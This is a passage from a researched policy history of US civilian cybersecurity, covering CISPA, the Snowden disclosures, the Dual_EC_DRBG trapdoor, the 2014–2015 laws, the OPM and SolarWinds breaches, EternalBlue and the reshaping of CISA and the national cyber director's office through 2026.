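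CISPA's defenders could reasonably answer part of this. Sharing under the bill was voluntary, and the NSA could not use it to demand data. A DHS centre would also have had to forward some of what it received to the NSA, because DHS lacked the skill to analyse it all, so sending data to DHS first would only have filtered what reached the NSA. The remaining disagreement was whether that filtering was worth the delay. A delay matters a great deal in an attack that spreads in minutes, but much less in most espionage, which can go on for months before anyone notices. DHS could also have automated much of the filtering.

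### The veto threat and the Senate votes

On 25 April 2012 the White House announced that Obama's senior advisers would recommend that he veto CISPA. They objected that the bill treated domestic cybersecurity as an intelligence activity and insisted that DHS, as a civilian agency, needed a central role in exchanging information with companies. They also said the bill's privacy protections were weak and that it set no standards for critical infrastructure. The House passed the bill the next day by 248 votes to 168, and the Senate never took it up.

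Lieberman and Collins then had the only bill with a realistic chance of reaching the President with his support, but it failed too. Ending debate in the Senate required 60 votes, and the motions to do so failed 52 to 46 on 2 August and 51 to 47 on 14 November.

The dispute over security standards did more to defeat the bill than the dispute over which agency would receive companies' data. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, and most Republican senators saw even voluntary standards as a step towards regulation by DHS. Yet Alexander had told the Senate in March that a former head of the NSA's defensive branch thought basic precautions could stop 80 percent of attacks. If that was roughly right, the part of the bill that businesses opposed most might have prevented more break-ins than any amount of data sharing. McCain's bill never came to a vote, and companies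 that wanted to warn the government still faced the same unclear laws at the start of 2013.

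## 2013 to 2015: the Snowden disclosures and the settlement in law

In April 2013 the House passed CISPA again, by 288 votes to 127, and its supporters seemed to be gaining ground. Seven weeks later newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied from the agency. The Senate never took up the bill. Most of the documents concerned spying abroad, but two of the NSA programmes they exposed, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records and an effort to weaken commercial encryption, changed the argument over civilian cybersecurity.

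### Phone records

The NSA collected the phone records under section 215 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, with orders from a court that meets in secret. In August 2013, Obama appointed five advisers to review the agency's work. Their report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (Clarke, Morell and colleagues, 2013), explained that the records included the numbers at both ends of a call and its date and time, but not what the callers said. The government stored the records so that analysts could look for links to suspected terrorists.

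Although a court had approved the collection and it did not involve hackers, the disclosures hurt the NSA's case because the agency's defenders had been asking the public to trust strict rules that nobody outside could see at work. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden had asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, and apologised for the answer after the disclosures.

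There is only indirect evidence that the phone programme made it politically impossible for the NSA to lead on civilian cybersecurity, since Alexander had already turned the job down in 2009 and again in 2012. Clarke and colleagues reported only "a current lack of trust" in the agency's commitment to defence, based on their talks with outside experts. The disclosures did more damage to McCain's idea that companies could send their data directly to the NSA. In June 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records and left them with the phone companies, roughly as the advisers had proposed.

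### How Dual_EC_DRBG could hide a trapdoor

In September 2013 the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian reported that the NSA was undermining encryption standards, according to *It’s not you, it’s me* by the campaign group Access Now. One leaked document described a programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. Cryptographers soon suspected Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST had recommended since 2006.

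Encryption depends on keys that outsiders cannot guess, but a computer follows instructions exactly and has no easy way to produce unpredictable numbers. It therefore collects a little real randomness, from sources such as the timing of keystrokes, and uses a formula to stretch it into as many random-looking numbers as it needs. The formula is public, so its internal number, which changes at every step, must stay secret. Anyone who learns that number can run the formula and get the user's keys, however strong the cipher is.

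The formula in Dual_EC_DRBG uses an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a large set of points with a rule for adding them together. Multiplying a point by a number is quick. Working backwards from the result to the number is so slow that nobody can do it in practice. The standard gave everyone the same two points, P and Q. If the secret number is *s*, each step has two parts:

1. The generator multiplies Q by *s*, takes one coordinate of the resulting point, drops 16 bits of it and releases the rest as its random output.
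2. It multiplies P by *s* and takes one coordinate of that point as the next secret number.

Suppose that whoever supplied the points had picked Q first and multiplied it by a secret number *d* to get P. Computers often send some random numbers in the open while setting up a secure connection. From one such output, the supplier can try all 65,536 values of the missing 16 bits to recover the point *s* × Q. Because P is *d* × Q, multiplying that point by *d* gives *s* × P, which gives him the next secret number. From then on he can calculate everything the generator produces, including the keys.

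An outsider who looks at P and Q can't find *d* or tell whether anyone has it. If someone chose the points at random, nobody has it.

### How the generator got into a federal standard

The most detailed account comes from the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), which includes individual reports by outside experts. The industry committee X9 began work on a standard for random-number generators in 1998. The NSA contributed Dual_EC_DRBG to that standard. NIST also took part and later based its own standard on X9's. NIST's staff concentrated on the designs they understood best, and nobody at NIST was then an expert in elliptic curves.

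In 2005, researchers pointed out that whoever chose P and Q could have a trapdoor. In 2006, researchers showed that the random-number generator's output was slightly biased, which should have disqualified it. The obvious remedy for the bias was to drop more bits from each output. Each extra bit dropped would also have doubled the number of values an eavesdropper had to try, so dropping enough bits would have made the trapdoor useless. The NSA told NIST that the remedy was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

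In response to the trapdoor warning, NIST added a method for generating other points, but it still recommended the original points, which the NSA had supplied. A product had to include the original points to pass NIST's validation tests. NIST's staff later explained that the Defense Department was already using the generator as designed and that they had thought a trapdoor unlikely. In 2007, after two researchers publicly described the problem, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the generator.

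The algorithm stayed in the standard until the leaks. More than 50 validated products included it, and some versions of a widely sold software library from the security company RSA used it by default. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) reports that it was not in wide use, because experts had long distrusted it. NIST advised against using it within days of the September 2013 stories and withdrew its support in April 2014.

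### What the outside reviewers concluded

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and one of the seven experts, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had built a trapdoor. He thought NIST had believed in good faith that there was none, but had "deferred extensively to NSA". Steven Lipner of Microsoft noted that, as far as he knew, nobody had confirmed Snowden's allegations. The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, which drew on the individual reports, criticised NIST's procedures but made no finding about a trapdoor. The NSA sent nobody to the experts' main meeting, and NIST had to wait for the agency to clear their correspondence for release.

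One NIST employee told the experts that NIST had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether a standard should include anything that could have one. NIST could have answered the second question without knowing what the NSA had done. It could have chosen new points in public, using a procedure already in the standard's appendix.

Felten argued that the suspected trapdoors were not the kind some people defend, which only the NSA could use. With Dual_EC_DRBG, for instance, a software company or a dishonest employee could substitute other points and gain a trapdoor of their own. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced Q, one of the points, which would have let anyone who knew the matching number decrypt customers' traffic.

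NIST could not simply stop listening to the NSA, though. Felten listed cases in which the agency's advice had made standards stronger. For example, the NSA had proposed changes to the internal tables of the Data Encryption Standard, and cryptographers later found that these changes protected the cipher against an attack they had not known about at the time. But the NSA had also argued for a shorter key in the same cipher, and Felten knew of no technical justification for it. NIST could therefore benefit from the NSA's advice only if it could tell the good advice from the bad.

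Vint Cerf, an Internet pioneer, therefore wanted NIST to hire more cryptographers and mathematicians. The committee agreed. It also recommended that NIST seek changes to its legal duty to consult the NSA, which dated from the 1987 Act, wherever that duty hindered independent work. NIST and the NSA had already replaced their 1989 memorandum in 2010. The new version kept the joint review of security techniques before publication but dropped the clause that froze a disputed standard until the Secretaries or the President settled the dispute. NIST (2015) reported back to the committee in February 2015.

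Suspicion also spread to standards with no known fault. The NSA had supplied the starting values for 15 elliptic curves in NIST's digital signature standard. Felten found no evidence of a weakness in the curves but could not rule one out, and advised NIST to generate new ones in public.

The NSA's help with the standard for Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator, is probably the clearest case in this history of the conflict between the agency's missions. NIST had the legal authority to refuse the generator but lacked the expertise to see why it should.

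### The advisers' plan for the NSA

Clarke and colleagues made 46 recommendations, several about the NSA's structure. The group was hardly hostile to intelligence work, since Richard Clarke had held the White House cyberspace post that Bush abolished in 2003 and another member, Michael Morell, had been acting director of the CIA. It called the NSA indispensable but doubted that anyone starting from scratch would design the agency in its present form.

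The group wanted to move the Information Assurance Directorate, the NSA's defensive arm, into a separate agency within the Defense Department. It gave the usual reason, the conflict between the NSA's offensive and defensive missions, and added that the conflict had grown worse. The military could once repair its own equipment by secret order while its spies kept exploiting the same weakness elsewhere, but nobody can secretly order millions of companies to install a patch.

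The group also noticed that success looks different in each mission. An analyst who breaks into a foreign network has something new to show senior managers, but little happens when defence succeeds, so defence may lose arguments over money and attention even if nobody intends it to. The group accepted that experts learn from working on both attack and defence, but argued that they could keep working together from separate agencies. That seems optimistic, given how slowly classified warnings had reached US-CERT.

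In an ideal world, they wrote, the directorate would become the core of DHS's cyber capability. This would have put expertise and authority in the same civilian department, which the government had never managed to do. They dropped the idea because they expected Congress to resist moving the money out of the Defense Department's budget.

They also recommended that the NSA and Cyber Command have different leaders, since military doctrine does not normally put an intelligence chief in charge of combat. They wanted the Senate to confirm the NSA's director and the job to be open to civilians.

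Little of this happened. In December 2013, days before the public saw the report, the White House announced that one officer would continue to lead both organisations. emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President's Review Group Recommendation* (2016), a blog post, complains that Obama had pre-empted the proposals and that the NSA's 2016 reorganisation, which merged its defensive and intelligence arms, contradicted them. Congress made the director's post subject to Senate confirmation, but the next director, Admiral Mike Rogers, was again a military officer. In April 2014 the White House said it had revived a process in which several agencies weigh whether to disclose a software flaw. This addressed the conflict between the NSA's missions without moving any staff.

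### Searching the Internet for hackers' signatures

In June 2015 the New York Times and ProPublica reported, from Snowden's documents, that the NSA had been looking for hackers in Internet traffic on American soil. The agency relied on section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets it collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each person. In 2012 the Justice Department had secretly allowed it to search cables for Internet addresses and signatures that it could tie to foreign governments. The NSA had also sought permission to search for hackers it could not link to any foreign power.

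The technique resembled EINSTEIN's, but EINSTEIN scanned only the traffic of federal agencies, whose staff had clicked through a notice. The cables also carried private messages. The NSA could also collect Americans' files without targeting any American. If a foreign hacker copied a hospital's patient records and sent them abroad, a search for the hacker's signature might pick up the records along with his commands.

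Officials answered that people should expect the government to gather intelligence on foreign powers that break into American networks. This was reasonable, since watching foreign spies is the NSA's job and Alexander had openly described watching one steal from a defence contractor. But Congress was then considering a new bill on information sharing. A threat indicator that a company gave the government might become another search term, and few people outside the government had known that such searches existed.

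### The 2014 laws

The first part of the settlement was less controversial. On 18 December 2014 Obama signed several cybersecurity bills, two of which dealt with DHS's role.

The National Cybersecurity Protection Act put DHS's existing operations centre, the National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center, into law. The U.S. Code, which includes changes from the following year, describes it as a "Federal civilian interface" for sharing threat information with government bodies and private organisations. A later Secretary or President could not abolish the centre or move it to Fort Meade without new legislation.

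The Federal Information Security Modernization Act let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue binding operational directives, which are compulsory instructions to civilian agencies to deal with a known or reasonably suspected threat, weakness or risk. Bush's 2008 directive had asked for something similar, but only as far as existing law allowed, whereas the new act required it. The budget office could still revise or cancel a directive, and DHS still had no authority over national security systems or the systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

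### The 2015 sharing act

Congress took another year to pass a law on information sharing by private companies. The House passed two bills in 2015, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing*, the Senate passed its own on 27 October. Negotiators combined them, and Congress attached the result to a large spending bill that Obama signed on 18 December. The main part of the combined bill was the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 sharing act). The negotiators explained the final text in the Congressional Record's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2015).

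Suppose an electricity company finds an email carrying malicious code. Under the act it may record the code and the address that sent it. Sharing them is voluntary, but the company must first remove any personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat, or use software that does so. It then sends these indicators to a DHS portal, which passes them on automatically to other agencies. In return, if it follows the act's rules, nobody can sue the company for sharing them, antitrust law does not apply to its exchanges with other companies, and the public cannot request the data. Regulators may not use the indicators against the company's lawful activities.

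The act let the President designate a second portal if he certified the need and explained it to Congress, but that portal could not be in the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The NSA could still help build and run the technology behind a civilian portal. DHS also forwarded the indicators to other agencies, including the Defense Department and the intelligence director's office, so the NSA could see much of the same data moments later.

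A company could still contact the NSA directly. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015), a report on an earlier version of the bill, explains that the bill left existing arrangements alone and did not require anyone to use the portal. But a company that sent indicators electronically by another route generally did not get the new protection from lawsuits, except for follow-up messages about indicators it had already shared and reports to its own regulator. This legal incentive to use DHS was weaker than a ban on other routes, but probably enough to persuade a cautious company lawyer.

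Other parts of the same law strengthened DHS's hold on civilian networks. Congress authorised EINSTEIN to scan and block agencies' traffic and gave agencies a year to adopt it, or two months from when DHS made it available, if that was later. The Secretary could also issue emergency directives. By the end of 2015 the five functions for civilian federal networks were in these hands:

| Function | Formal holder | The NSA's part |
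|---|---|---|
| Set standards | NIST and the Secretary of Commerce | Advice that NIST had to seek but could reject |
| Inspect | DHS, with EINSTEIN now compulsory | Signatures and technology |
| Receive and share information | DHS's centre and portal | Foreign intelligence for DHS, and a copy of companies' indicators |
| Order fixes | DHS, now by statute | None |
| Respond to incidents | The affected agency, with DHS's help | Technical help on request |

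### What the critics still objected to

Wyden cast the only vote against the bill when the committee approved it 14 to 1 in March 2015. He called information-sharing legislation without adequate privacy protections "a surveillance bill by another name". The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other groups opposed the bill for much the same reasons.

One objection was that the duty to remove personal information covered only what a company knew to be both personal and unrelated to the threat, so a company that didn't look carefully had less to remove. Wyden wanted companies to share personal information only when it was necessary to describe a threat. The sponsors, led by Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, answered that the bill already listed what counted as an indicator and excluded everything else. Their committee added that trade associations thought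 even the existing duty might deter small companies. Both sides were probably right about the incentives, so a stricter duty would have protected privacy better but led companies to send fewer reports.

Martin Heinrich and Mazie Hirono, who voted for the bill, complained that it did not tell DHS to clean the data before forwarding it. DHS was also worried. In July 2015 its deputy secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, wrote to Senator Al Franken that sharing in real time without delay or modification raised concerns about privacy and analysis. The case for a civilian recipient had rested largely on its filtering the data, which a portal that forwarded everything instantly would not do. The final text allowed limited exceptions to automatic sharing if the agencies agreed on them in advance, which left DHS some room to filter but gave the recipients a say in how much.

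The critics had more success on how the government could use the data. The committee's version let officials use indicators to investigate serious violent felonies, which need not involve hacking. The final act limited their use in criminal investigations mostly to certain cyber-related offences, specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, and serious threats to children. Wyden had also wanted people to be able to recover damages if the government broke the rules, as the July 2012 Senate bill would have allowed, but Congress relied instead on reports by inspectors general and GAO.

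Wyden also doubted that information sharing would do much for security. He thought it more important that network owners follow good practices and that agencies stop weakening standards. The committee voted 12 to 3 against his amendment to prohibit the government from requiring companies to build weaknesses into their products. The vote came 18 months after the Dual_EC_DRBG disclosures, though the amendment would not have stopped an agency from persuading a standards body to adopt a weak design.

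Susan Collins objected from the other direction, because she thought a voluntary system was too weak for the most important infrastructure. DHS had identified 63 organisations where a single cyber incident could cause at least $50 billion in economic damage, or $25 billion along with 2,500 immediate deaths or severe harm to national security. She proposed requiring the most critical operators to report successful break-ins, while reporting would stay voluntary for everyone else. The committee rejected her amendment 8 to 7.

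## 2015 to 2026: the civilian lead in practice

By the end of 2015, supporters of a civilian lead had most of what they had asked Congress for, but a foreign intelligence service had already stolen data from one of the agencies DHS was supposed to protect.

### The break-in at the Office of Personnel Management

In the summer of 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the government's staff records, announced that intruders had copied the personnel records of 4.2 million people and the background files of 21.5 million. The background files came from security clearance applications and covered applicants' relatives, debts, drug use and foreign contacts. OPM later said the intruders had also taken 5.6 million people's fingerprints. American officials blamed China. The files would help a spy service work out who had access to secrets and who might be open to blackmail.

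In a 2016 report, the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee reconstructed the break-in. In March 2014 US-CERT, the DHS warning centre, told OPM that someone was taking data from its network. OPM and US-CERT watched the intruder for two months to learn what he was after, then removed him in late May. By then a second intruder had entered with a login stolen from a contractor. Nobody noticed him, and he copied the background files that summer.

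Yoran had warned in 2009 that spies prefer to watch an intruder, while the people who run the network want him out. At OPM the civilians chose to watch, for sensible reasons, and the second intruder had a working login that might have survived an earlier clean-up. Still, the case suggests that a civilian lead reduces this conflict but does not remove it.

OPM's own staff found the second intruder in April 2015, when they noticed a computer contacting a website whose name imitated OPM's. EINSTEIN, which searched for known threats, had missed him because it had no signature for his software. After OPM passed on the details, DHS wrote a signature, and EINSTEIN helped show that the intruder had also reached OPM records in an Interior Department data centre.

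OPM's inspector general had recommended in November 2014 that the director consider shutting down systems that lacked a current security approval, but she kept them running. An inspector general can only make recommendations, and DHS did not gain statutory power to issue binding directives until December.

### What EINSTEIN could detect

GAO published its test of EINSTEIN in January 2016. The auditors checked whether EINSTEIN's signatures would recognise attacks on 489 known weaknesses in five widely used programs. The signatures gave some coverage for 29 of them, or about 6 percent. Because EINSTEIN only compared traffic with known patterns, it also could not detect unusual behaviour, such as a payroll computer sending files abroad at three in the morning.

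Coverage of agencies was patchy too. All 23 large civilian agencies required to use EINSTEIN were sending at least some traffic past its detection sensors, but only five were receiving the blocking service that the NSA's signatures were meant to strengthen. DHS had spent more than $1 billion on the programme by then. DHS accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations.

EINSTEIN was somewhat better than the 6 percent figure suggests. Software makers had already published these weaknesses, so most of them posed little risk to an agency that had installed its patches. One signature for a common attack may also be worth more than fifty for attacks that nobody attempts. But many agencies did not install their patches, and EINSTEIN existed partly to protect those agencies. The low figure is also consistent with the 2011 test on defence contractors, in which secret signatures added less than their advocates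 had expected.

### The portal that few companies used

DHS opened its automated portal for threat indicators in March 2016. Congress had fought for several years over whether companies should send their data to DHS or the NSA, but most companies turned out not to want to send much to either. DHS's inspector general found that by 2018 more than 200 organisations outside the federal government had connected to the portal, but only a handful had sent anything back. Users complained that the indicators they received lacked context. A defender can do little with an address without knowing who used it, when, or for what.

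The number of participants then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators shared fell by 93 percent, according to a 2024 review by the inspector general. Much of the drop in indicators came from a single federal agency that had stopped contributing over security concerns, so it is weak evidence of companies' attitudes. The low number of corporate contributors is better evidence. Most companies still did not share information, even though legal protection and a civilian recipient had removed two of the reasons companies gave for not sharing.

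This weakens a claim that both sides made in 2012, that choosing the right recipient would get companies to share data. The 2015 sharing act still has some use, because it also protects companies that warn one another, and many of them do so through industry centres or security firms without using the portal.

### Orders that agencies obeyed

DHS did best with binding directives, the power it had lacked longest. It issued its first in May 2015, a few weeks after OPM discovered its second intruder. DHS was already scanning agencies' Internet-facing computers from outside, and the directive gave each agency 30 days to fix any critical weakness the scans found. More than 300 had already been open longer than that, and by early 2016 agencies had fixed over 99 percent of them.

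GAO's 2020 review of the directives was fairly positive. Over four years, agencies had fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 critical weaknesses within the 30-day deadline. Compliance peaked at 87 percent in 2017 and later fell, and DHS officials blamed the decline partly on the 2018–19 government shutdown. Another directive, from 2016, led agencies to reduce the risks on more than 11,000 firewalls and similar devices.

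The auditors criticized DHS for often accepting an agency's word that it had complied, without checking. They also criticized how it worked with NIST, whose staff said that DHS tended to consult them only a week or two before issuing a directive and did not always use their comments. The scanning directive avoided the first problem because DHS could scan the same computer again and see whether the vulnerability was still there. That probably explains much of the directive's success, along with its specific requirement and fixed deadline.

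DHS has tightened the deadlines since. A 2021 directive required agencies to fix any weakness on a public list of those attackers were already using, normally within two weeks. By November 2026 the limit for some particularly dangerous weaknesses was three days, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. But patching quickly can also disrupt services. Patches for flaws identified by AI caused a string of outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies that autumn, according to a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

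### EternalBlue and the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate

While DHS was learning to give orders, the NSA's handling of a flaw in Windows became the most expensive known example of the conflict between its missions. The agency had found the flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers share files, and had written a tool, EternalBlue, that used it to take control of a machine without its owner clicking on anything. The Washington Post reported that the NSA used the tool for more than five years.

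In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools. The agency evidently feared that a tool called EternalBlue would be next and warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The group published EternalBlue in April. In May, North Korean hackers used it in WannaCry, malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers around the world and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. In June, Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion in damage, by a later White House estimate.

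Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months before WannaCry, and computers with the patch were safe from EternalBlue itself. The White House said WannaCry had infected no federal systems. NotPetya had other ways of spreading, so one unpatched machine could endanger others on its network. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles, but the comparison leaves out the patch. Still, Microsoft could have issued the patch years earlier if the NSA had told it about the flaw, and far fewer computers would have been exposed in 2017.

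Keeping the flaw secret had therefore been a bet that the NSA could protect its tool. The usual argument for withholding a flaw is about whether a rival will discover it independently, but here a rival obtained the agency's own work. In November 2017 the White House published the rules agencies use to decide whether to disclose a flaw, and the NSA still took part in those decisions.

In October 2019 the NSA opened a Cybersecurity Directorate under Anne Neuberger. This gave the agency's defensive work a senior, publicly visible leader again after the 2016 merger, but did not make it the separate agency that Obama's advisers had wanted. The directorate would concentrate on protecting national security systems and defence contractors, using the NSA's intelligence.

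It soon produced a good example of the two missions helping each other. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a flaw in the way Windows checked digital signatures, which could have let an attacker disguise malicious software as a trusted program. The agency allowed Microsoft to credit it by name, which was new. The day the patch came out, DHS's cybersecurity agency, which had the authority over civilian agencies that the NSA lacked, ordered them to install it within ten business days. The exchange worked because the NSA decided to disclose the flaw, and outsiders still had no way to know how many others it was keeping secret.

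### From directorate to agency

The agency that gave that order was barely a year old. Until November 2018, DHS ran its cybersecurity work from the National Protection and Programs Directorate, a name from which a job applicant or a power company could learn almost nothing about its work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act renamed it CISA and made it an operating agency of the department, like the Coast Guard or the Secret Service, with a director who reported to the Secretary.

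This dealt with the problem of rank that GAO had described in 2005, but the act gave CISA no new authority over private companies, and CISA's directives still applied only to civilian agencies. CISA issued its first emergency directive in January 2019, during a government shutdown. Attackers were tampering with the records that tell computers where to find a website so they could route traffic meant for agencies through their own servers. CISA told agencies to check those records.

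The defence law for 2021 let CISA search civilian agencies' networks without asking first, which gave it the full inspection function. The law also let CISA subpoena Internet providers to identify the owners of vulnerable equipment, because CISA could often see a water plant's exposed controller online without knowing whose it was. CISA issued 47 of these subpoenas in 2021.

CISA also took up election security, after Russian hackers probed state election systems in 2016. It helped state and local officials protect voting and registration systems, and set up a website to rebut false rumours about the vote. On 12 November 2020 it published a statement by election officials calling the election the most secure in American history. Five days later President Trump, who was claiming that fraud had cost him the election, dismissed CISA's first director, Chris Krebs, by tweet.

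People had preferred a civilian agency partly because it would work in the open, but an agency that publishes its judgements gives a president more to object to. Krebs lost his job for a public statement. The NSA's leadership was not safe from dismissal either, since Trump dismissed its director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025.

### SolarWinds

Less than a month after Krebs left, the civilian system's largest failure came to light. SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software lets organisations monitor their own networks. Orion needs access to almost everything on a network to do this, which also makes it an excellent place to hide. The United States later attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. It went roughly as follows:

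1. The hackers got into SolarWinds' own network by September 2019 and practised changing its software without anyone noticing.
2. In February 2020 they planted a program that slipped a hidden entrance into Orion while the company was assembling a new version.
3. SolarWinds signed the result as genuine and sent it out as a routine update from March. Nearly 18,000 customers installed it.
4. On each network the hidden code waited for up to two weeks and then looked up a website address. The lookup itself told the hackers whose network it was on.
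5. They ignored most of the victims. For the few that interested them, they connected the code to a second server and used it to steal logins and read email, including email stored with Microsoft.

They went on to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. One of the nine was DHS.

EINSTEIN missed the attack for the reason GAO's test had suggested it would. The malicious code was new, so no detection signature existed for it. The update that carried it came from a trusted supplier and had a valid digital signature. The hackers also used servers inside the United States whose addresses had no record of misuse, so the connections looked like ordinary business traffic.

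A simpler defence would have worked better. In 2021 CISA told Senator Wyden that blocking Orion's outgoing connections to the Internet would have neutralised the hidden code, and that some organisations had done so. It added that not every agency could operate that way. This supports Yoran's 2009 point that money spent on central monitoring might do more good in the agencies themselves.

As far as the public record shows, the NSA didn't detect the attack either. It isn't allowed to monitor traffic between an American company's network and an American server, and the Russians had evidently planned around that limit. But they had also spent more than a year preparing the operation from abroad, where the NSA is supposed to watch them. SolarWinds listed the Pentagon and the NSA among its customers, and the NSA already had the authority to inspect the military's computers.

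FireEye, a private security company, discovered the breach. In late 2020 one of its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone to approve an employee's logins. The employee said the phone was not his. FireEye traced the intruder through its network until Orion was the only remaining explanation, then examined the software's code and found the backdoor. It published its findings on 13 December. That night CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect Orion or switch it off by noon the next day.

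The discovery involved some luck, since FireEye was a security company and better than most at investigating itself. The Justice Department had noticed odd traffic from a trial copy of Orion in May 2020, but neither it nor the outside firms it called in found the cause. FireEye also had no general duty to tell the government, and a company more worried about its share price might have kept quiet.

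### The "blind spot"

General Paul Nakasone, who led both the NSA and Cyber Command, told senators in March 2021 that the attack had exposed a "blind spot". Foreign hackers could rent a server in the United States, use it for a few days and abandon it before investigators obtained a warrant. The NSA could track them up to the US border and the FBI could take over from there, but the hackers moved faster than the agencies could make the handover.

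His description was accurate, and it's the best argument anyone has made for wider NSA powers at home. The agency may know which foreign group rents which servers, but that knowledge is much less useful if the agency loses sight of the group whenever it picks a server in Virginia. The NSA can already search international cables for hackers' signatures, as the Snowden documents revealed, but that doesn't help when both ends of the connection are in the United States.

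It's less clear that such powers would have caught SolarWinds. EINSTEIN was allowed to see the traffic, and the traffic looked normal to it. The NSA would have needed to know in advance that a particular server belonged to the SVR, and with that knowledge it could have warned the FBI without watching anyone's traffic. Privacy groups could also reply that the government would be monitoring Americans' communications to make up for a failure of foreign intelligence.

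Nakasone and the Biden administration both said they were not seeking new legal powers. The administration focused instead on the agencies' own computers and on reporting by companies. A May 2021 order required agencies to install software that looks for suspicious behaviour on each machine, and gave CISA access to the results. Congress gave CISA another $650 million that spring.

In 2022, after criminals shut down a major fuel pipeline, Congress also required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks to CISA within 72 hours. Susan Collins had lost a committee vote on a similar idea seven years earlier. The requirement takes effect only once CISA completes the detailed rules, which it had not done by the end of 2025.

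A later break-in suggests that the emphasis on agencies' own records was right. In June 2023, State Department analysts noticed unusual activity in the logs of the department's Microsoft-hosted email, and so uncovered a Chinese operation against more than 20 organisations. The department had paid extra for detailed logs and had written its own alert for this kind of activity. The alert worked without CISA or the NSA having to see the traffic.

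### A director with few powers

Obama appointed a White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2009, and Trump's first administration abolished the job in 2018. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up, proposed a replacement that a president could not abolish so easily. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021, with a director whom the Senate must confirm.

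The director advises the President and coordinates strategy across departments. He can review agencies' cybersecurity budgets, but he can't move the money or give orders to CISA or the NSA. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier 2026) cites an early criticism by John Costello and Mark Montgomery that the law gave the office many responsibilities and few powers the President didn't already hold. The office's influence therefore depends on how much the President trusts the director. It had 85 employees in 2026, and Trump proposed to cut its budget by $3 million.

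Congress chose this arrangement. Presidents dislike having Congress tell them how to use their advisers, and a director who could command the Pentagon and DHS would be closer to a cabinet secretary than a coordinator. The office also could not employ many engineers of its own without competing with the agencies it coordinates.

The third director, Sean Cairncross, had been a Republican Party official and told the Senate that he lacked a technical background in cyber. In the spring of 2026 the administration had to respond to Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that could carry out cyberattacks. Frazier, relying partly on Politico, describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the one pushing for action because he thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. But the Journal's story credits Cairncross with helping to lead the response and with carrying out the executive order that followed.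 Both accounts can be true, since a coordinator may run the meetings while a more powerful secretary makes the decisions.

Frazier wants Congress to follow the model of the US Trade Representative, a White House official to whom the law gives "primary responsibility" for trade policy. He acknowledges that this would only improve the odds of good policy. Such a law would probably help the director in disputes with departments, but it would help less when the President changes his mind after a phone call, as Trump reportedly did about a draft of the order that May.

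The office's weakness became obvious in November 2026. The administration removed Cairncross on the 19th, during the outages, and chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him. A nominee can't hold the same job on an acting basis, according to Asianet Newsable's *President Trump Sends 10 New Nominations to Senate Amid Cyber Shakeup*, so Jay Clayton is the temporary director. Isenstadt and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* that he is also the director of national intelligence.

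The country's intelligence chief therefore temporarily holds the White House post that coordinates civilian cybersecurity. Bush similarly made the intelligence director coordinator of his cybersecurity initiative in 2008. Clayton's appointment ends if the Senate confirms Davies, but she may inherit a smaller job. The White House plans to bring her office into a new structure under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, which gave no completion date. The move could give the national cyber director more access to decisions, or it could turn the office into a branch of the council staff, whose members the Senate doesn't confirm.

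### Cutting CISA

CISA had grown for most of its existence. It had about 3,700 positions when Trump returned to office in January 2025, and it lost roughly 1,000 people in the next few months. Some took buyouts and others lost their jobs. The losses continued through the year, and some of the remaining staff reportedly moved to immigration enforcement. A lapse in DHS funding in early 2026 reduced the agency's work further.

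The administration has given two reasons. One is that CISA should concentrate on its core work of defending federal networks and critical infrastructure. The other is that CISA took part in censorship. In 2020, DHS staff passed election officials' complaints about false posts to social media companies, and Republicans argued that the government was using the companies to silence people. A federal appeals court found in 2023 that CISA had probably violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 2024 because the plaintiffs had not shown that they had a right to sue, so it did not decide whether the practice was lawful.

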